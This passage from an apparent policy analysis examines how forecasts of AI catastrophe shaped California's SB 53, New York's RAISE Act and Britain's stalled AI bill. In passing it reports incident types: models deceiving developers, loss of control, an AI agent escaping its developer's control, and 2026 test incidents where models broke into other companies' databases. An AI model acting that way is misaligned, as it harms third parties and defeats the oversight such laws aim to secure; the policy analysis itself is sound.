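State legislators have gone further than the federal government. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold from Biden's revoked order, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use only internally.

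The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. No such incident had happened when legislators wrote the law, so they relied on expectations, with the help of an expert report that Governor Gavin Newsom had requested after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024. The experts argued in June 2025 that good policy should draw on prediction and modelling as well as observed harm, and recommended that the state require companies to disclose what they know.

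*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by thirteen researchers with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Policymakers who act early may lock in bad rules, and those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by generating evidence that legislators can use later. The case for such a law depends much less on forecasts than the case for a ban would, because a legislator who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent and one who puts it at 20 percent can both vote for disclosure.

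The forecasts contributed to the content of SB 53, which is one of their clearest effects in the United States. Politics also helped the bill pass. Its supporters had learned from the veto how much the governor would accept, Anthropic endorsed the new version, and in July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. It is hard to say whether legislators would have passed the bill without any of these.

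The catastrophe forecasts may also have left a gap in the law. Companies must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers a loss of control that kills or injures someone, harm from a catastrophic risk, stolen or altered weights that lead to injury, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. A model that breaks into another company's database during a test, without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer, may not meet this definition. Several incidents in 2026 were of this kind. Ziosi and colleagues list them among the formerly hypothetical risks that are now documented, and write that California will need to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

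The threshold could create another gap if better algorithms let companies train state-of-the-art models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A company that has trained even one larger model remains a covered developer. But the law requires a public report before the release of each new frontier model, and a model below the threshold may not count as one.

California's legislators expected definitions to become outdated, so they required the state's Department of Technology to review them every year, starting by January 1, 2027, in light of technological developments and international standards. This gives forecasters a fixed date and a responsible body, as Weiss's conditions for direct use require, but the department can only recommend changes for the legislature to make.

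New York's RAISE Act gives an agency more discretion. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53, including the $500 million revenue test. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Companies must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them and can make rules to carry out the law. That office could respond to a forecast by asking for different information without waiting for legislators, but it could not extend the law to companies that the statute leaves out. Illinois has since adopted a framework modeled on California's, according to Ziosi and colleagues.

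The Carnegie report is itself an attempt to influence regulators while California is still deciding how detailed companies' frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Ziosi and colleagues expect these early choices to have effects for years. One of them, Michael Chen, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. If Chen's expectations about AI influence how the office reads them, that influence may never appear in a citation. Others who contributed to the Carnegie report or advised on it have moved to Anthropic and OpenAI, which the law regulates.

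They also name a forecast that the present law does not deal with well, in which AI fully automates AI research and might cause an intelligence explosion. An annual review could be too slow. If progress sped up in February, the department's next recommendations might come eleven months later, and the legislature would then need time to act. A December 2025 presidential order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, which adds uncertainty because a company may put less effort into complying with a law it expects a court or Congress to overturn.

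### Britain's scenarios and its missing bill

The British government had one of the best early opportunities to connect foresight to regulation. It published the first version of the five GO-Science scenarios for 2030 in October 2023, a week before it hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In one scenario, highly capable but unpredictable AI agents spread through open release. In another, AI disappoints and investors lose interest. The scenarios were written for policymakers in general, and no regulator had a duty to use them.

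Existing UK regulators were already responsible for applying five broad principles, such as safety and fairness, within their own mandates. In February 2024 ministers asked a number of them to publish their approach to AI by April 30, including the risks in their sectors, their skills and their plans for the next 12 months. The request suited regulators, who plan by the year and oversee particular sectors, but it gave them little reason to use scenarios set in 2030. A medicines regulator could describe how it would handle diagnostic software, but none of the regulators was responsible for an AI agent that escapes its developer's control, one of the main concerns at the Bletchley summit.

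The government gave that problem to a new body, now called the AI Security Institute, which tests the most capable models. It relies on companies to cooperate voluntarily because it has no statutory power to demand access or stop a release. It has staff whose job is to follow frontier AI, and the scenarios' other readers often lacked such staff. But if the institute concludes from its tests and forecasts that a model is dangerous, it has to persuade the company or a minister to act.

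Both main British parties came to accept that the most capable AI systems might need a law. The Conservative government wrote in February 2024 that binding requirements for developers of highly capable general-purpose systems would probably become necessary. Labour promised in its election manifesto that summer to bring in binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and repeated the aim in the King's Speech in July without naming a bill. The main argument for a law was that AI was expected to become more capable, since existing regulators could already deal with most present uses.

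Ministers postponed the bill several times during 2025, and Britain still has no general AI statute. Press reports linked the delay to the government's wish to stay close to the Trump administration. The government also faced a dispute over AI and copyright and wanted AI investment to raise growth. AI became far more capable over the same two years, so the bill should have moved forward if expectations about AI were driving the timetable. The other explanations therefore fit the delay better.

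Meanwhile, regulators' powers over AI depended on Parliament's older laws. In January 2026 Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened an investigation into the social network X after people used its Grok chatbot to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Ofcom could act because the Online Safety Act covers platforms where users share content, but it could not examine the making of such images on Grok's separate app in the same way, because the Act did not cover every chatbot. In February ministers said they would close the gap. As with the EU's ban on the same kind of image, legislators responded to a visible harm within weeks, while the bill for the most powerful models, which ministers had justified mainly by what those models might do later, was still pending. Financial regulators needed no new legislation to include AI in the stress tests they already ran.
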